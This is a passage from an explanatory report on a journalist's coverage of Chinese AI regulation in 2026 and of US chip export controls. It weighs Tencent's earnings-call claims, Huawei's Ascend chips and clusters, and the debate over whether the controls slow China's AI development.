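Selling access to ChatGPT can break the AI rules too. Deng's colleague Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that in 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch ordered a small web studio to disable its ChatGPT service because it had not gone through a safety assessment. SAMR enforces competition law and the CAC enforces the Interim Measures, which is probably why registration did not come up in the Shangyun case.

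Apart from the article on the fines, Deng's feed for early 2026 has no articles on AI rules, including those on model approvals, the labelling of AI content and AI companions. The closest is a 15 January report on a planned "white list" for moving sensitive data between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Officials and business leaders hoped the list would help AI and financial technology in the region.

### New rules in 2026

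Since 2023 China has mostly added separate rules for particular uses of AI. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and with a hidden marker, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026). In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital humans. The Next Web reported that they covered consent for using a person's likeness.

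China's measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Providers must warn users against relying too heavily on these services, which cannot aim to replace social interaction (Fortune, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were closing their AI companion services. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that China has a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems early, and mentioned suicides of young people in the United States after conversations with AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China accepted 133 services in September and October, one of which was human-like.

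In July, the authorities released seven national standards for AI agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry newsletter. The standards are meant to let agents from different companies work together. They cover how an agent identifies itself, describes what it can do, finds other agents and calls software tools. The standards are non-binding guidance.

In April, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, judged in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that China's regulatory system for AI had largely taken shape. It still lacked a general AI law. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on one, according to Merits & Tree.

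## Her reporting on US chip export controls

Chinese AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which advanced chips China can buy. Deng has covered the effects mainly by reporting on Tencent, which buys AI chips, and Huawei, which designs them.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The aim was to stop China from amassing the computing power to develop and run advanced models at scale, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H800, to comply. In October 2023 Washington extended the ban to the H800, and Nvidia followed with the even weaker H20.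 The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

That December the administration announced it would also approve the H200, a far stronger chip. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Deng's colleague Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

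According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced that the company had stopped shipping them to China, without saying why or whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this too. The rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total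 processing performance". This is the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Three accounts of one earnings call

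On 15 November 2023, about a month after Washington banned the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations". Deng's article *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* opens with that assurance. She wrote that Tencent was "downplaying the impact" of the new rules while indicating that it would look for Chinese alternatives. Tencent had been the first company to order the H800, and Lau said its inventory of AI chips was one of the largest in China.

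Reuters gave more weight to the harm to Tencent. Its report, which the South African site BusinessLive published as *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local*, opens with both the stockpile and a warning that the restrictions would eventually affect Tencent's cloud services. Lau said the ban was affecting Tencent's ability to rent computing power to other companies.

In the Fortune article *The U.S.’s efforts to stymie Chinese chip production are not watertight*, Meyer (2023) used the call as evidence about US policy, writing that the controls were having a big effect, though perhaps less than the White House had hoped. Meyer took Lau's words from Reuters, so the article doesn't independently confirm them. It also seems to confuse Baidu with Huawei, crediting Baidu with supplying local alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Baidu was a Huawei customer and had just ordered 1,600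 of its Ascend 910B chips.

The three accounts are compatible, because Tencent could protect its own models for a while by using its stock of chips carefully and still have less to spare for cloud customers. Deng and Reuters quote the same phrase about generations, so Lau almost certainly used it. Deng's opening sentence correctly attributes the claim to the company, but her headline goes further than the evidence, because "can shoulder" presents Lau's judgment as a fact. Lau had good reason to reassure investors, and nobody outside Tencent could count the chips.

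### How the forecast held up

Lau's forecast is hard to test because "generation" has no fixed length. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that Tencent released a major version of Hunyuan every two months on average in 2026. If each version counts as a generation, a couple of generations would last four months, and he presumably meant much longer. Looking at how Tencent divided its chips and whether it ran short is more useful.

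In 2023 Lau planned to keep most of the high-performance chips for training and move inference to weaker ones. By May 2025 Tencent was doing nearly the reverse. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that the company was using stockpiled chips in businesses that earn money, such as advertising and games, and training its language models on "a smaller cluster" with what Lau called "very good training results".

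That supports the forecast, since a company desperate for training chips would not have moved them to advertising. However, its 2025 stock probably included more than the H800s it had in 2023, because Nvidia had been free to sell the H20 in China for much of the time between. Lau was also the only person to judge the training results. And because Yuanbao used DeepSeek's R1, falling behind in training did the company less harm.

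Lau was less comfortable on the earnings call of 18 November 2026. He told analysts that Tencent's next model might take longer to release because the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, whether they rented it or built it overseas (Yicai Global, *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026). He called the restrictions "unfortunate" (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). His mention of overseas computing suggests that the delay would come from the new rule on remote access, so the H800 stockpile seems to have done what he said it would.

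Chip supply did not hold down Tencent's total spending in 2026. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan (about US$12.2 billion), up 527 per cent from a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. Lau also said that equipment prices were unusually high, so Tencent's computing power probably grew by less than its spending.

The warning about cloud services looks weaker in hindsight. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, had so far seen no harm to the cloud business from the limits on advanced chips, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Cloud revenue grew 35 per cent in the quarter. In its results announcement, Tencent attributed the faster growth partly to its decision to allocate more computing power to chip rental, the service Lau had expected to suffer. The business might have grown even faster without the controls, but by late 2026 it showed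 no sign of the decline that Reuters had led readers to expect.

Tencent had the least success in finding Chinese chips for training. Lau said in 2023 that the company would look for them, and three years later he said that Chinese suppliers could fully support inference, but he still expected the restrictions to slow training. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. After the latest restrictions, Tencent and ByteDance were expected to prioritize domestic chips in their budgets, according to Reuters sources cited in The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026).

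### Huawei's chips and clusters

In March 2026 Deng wrote four articles about Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. On 20 March she reported the launch of the Atlas 350, an accelerator card for inference built around the new Ascend 950PR chip. Huawei presented the card at its partner conference as faster than Nvidia's H20. Deng's use of "boasting" attributes the comparison to Huawei, but the headline calls the card "powerful" without attribution.

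The H20 is a low standard for comparison. Nvidia made it by cutting down the H200, which McGuire calculates has more than six times its processing power. By March Washington had also agreed to license the H200, so the H20 was no longer the best American chip a Chinese company might hope to buy. The comparison is fairer for inference than for training, because Nvidia cut the H20's processing power much more than its memory speed, which inference often depends on. This is also a reason for caution about Huawei's claim, since a card can beat the H20 at arithmetic and still produce text more slowly.

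On Huawei's published roadmap, the Ascend 950PR has less processing power than the older Ascend 910C. McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to get advanced chips made in China.

Huawei is trying to make up for slower chips by connecting many of them. On 2 March, Deng reported that the company would show its Atlas 950 SuperPoD outside China for the first time, at the MWC trade fair in Barcelona. The system links 8,192 processor cards so that they can work on one job. This approach can work for training large models, which developers already divide among thousands of chips, but the connections must be fast enough to keep all the chips busy.

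McGuire estimates that the best American chips of 2025 have about five times the processing power of the 910C. By that estimate, a SuperPoD has at most the processing power of about 1,640 of those American chips, or 23 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. The buyer has to power and cool all 8,192 cards, along with the equipment that connects them. Chips made with an older process also do less work per unit of electricity. China can probably supply the extra electricity, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where it equals or surpasses the United States, but a shortage of chips would be harder to overcome.

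On 31 March, Deng reported that Huawei's net profit rose 8.6 per cent to 68 billion yuan (US$9.8 billion) in 2025 and its revenue rose 2.2 per cent to 880.9 billion yuan, according to the company's annual report. The figures show that US sanctions have not crippled Huawei, but they include phones and telecoms equipment, so they give little information about its AI chips. In January, she had reported that Huawei overtook Apple in China's phone market in 2025, shipping 46.7 million phones against Apple's 46.2 million.

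### The dispute over whether the controls work

McGuire argues that the controls are holding China back and that Washington should keep them. The argument depends on both the number and the quality of chips Huawei can make. McGuire's median case uses the high end of public estimates for 2025, and the high case doubles that figure.

| Year | Huawei AI chips, median case | Huawei AI chips, high case | High case as a share of Nvidia's total computing power |
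|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

McGuire expects Huawei's share to fall even as its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia will make more and better chips. Export controls on manufacturing equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip maker, at the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for the A100. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, which Washington restricted in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but would have only enough of this memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

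McGuire is an advocate, but the assumptions are generous to Huawei, and the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. One comparison is misleading, however. McGuire expects Huawei to make about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable systems from Nvidia, a gap of about 500 to one. A SuperPoD has 8,192 chips and an Nvidia system has 72, so the gap in chips is about four to one, before allowing for Nvidia's better chips. The figure of 600 is also a ceiling, because it would use nearly every Ascend 950 chip in the high case and leave almost none for cards such as the Atlas 350.

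Events have also weakened two of McGuire's supporting points. One was a Goldman Sachs projection that capital spending by China's big cloud companies would remain largely flat until 2027, but Tencent's spending in 2026 has already contradicted it. The other was that Beijing had blocked the H20 to negotiate for better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing held up most of those too. Beijing may have been waiting for even better chips, but it now seems more likely that it wanted to protect Chinese chip makers.

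The opposing view is that controls give Chinese chip makers customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition. Those customers bring revenue, and their engineers adapt their software to the new chips. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, and analysts quoted by BusinessLive already saw the move towards Huawei as a threat to its lead. In November 2026 Yicai Global reported Mitchell's comment that Chinese chips were producing far more text than Tencent had expected a year before, largely because inference had become more efficient. Lau expected all Chinese AI companies to rely on domestic chips eventually.

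Deng reported on another part of this effort in January 2026. SpacemiT, a start-up in Hangzhou, had raised more than 600 million yuan (US$86 million) and was preparing to mass-produce server processors based on RISC-V, an alternative to the chip architectures of Intel and Arm. In April, she and Ann Cao wrote about Alibaba's AI cluster, which is also part of the effort. Such investment is hard to attribute to US controls alone, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency in chips and has limited imports that Washington was willing to allow.

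The evidence from late 2026 favours McGuire on training. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun said the controls were delaying new Chinese models, and Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and recover only in 2028. The case for substituting domestic chips is stronger for inference, where Tencent says they are already good enough.

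Both sides can be right, because one is arguing mostly about who sells the chips and the other about how much computing power China has. Chinese suppliers could take most of their home market and still provide less computing power than Nvidia would have sold there. The balance would change if SMIC moved beyond 7 nanometres or Huawei secured enough memory. Huawei's roadmap schedules the Ascend 960, its first chip more powerful than the H200, for the last quarter of 2027.
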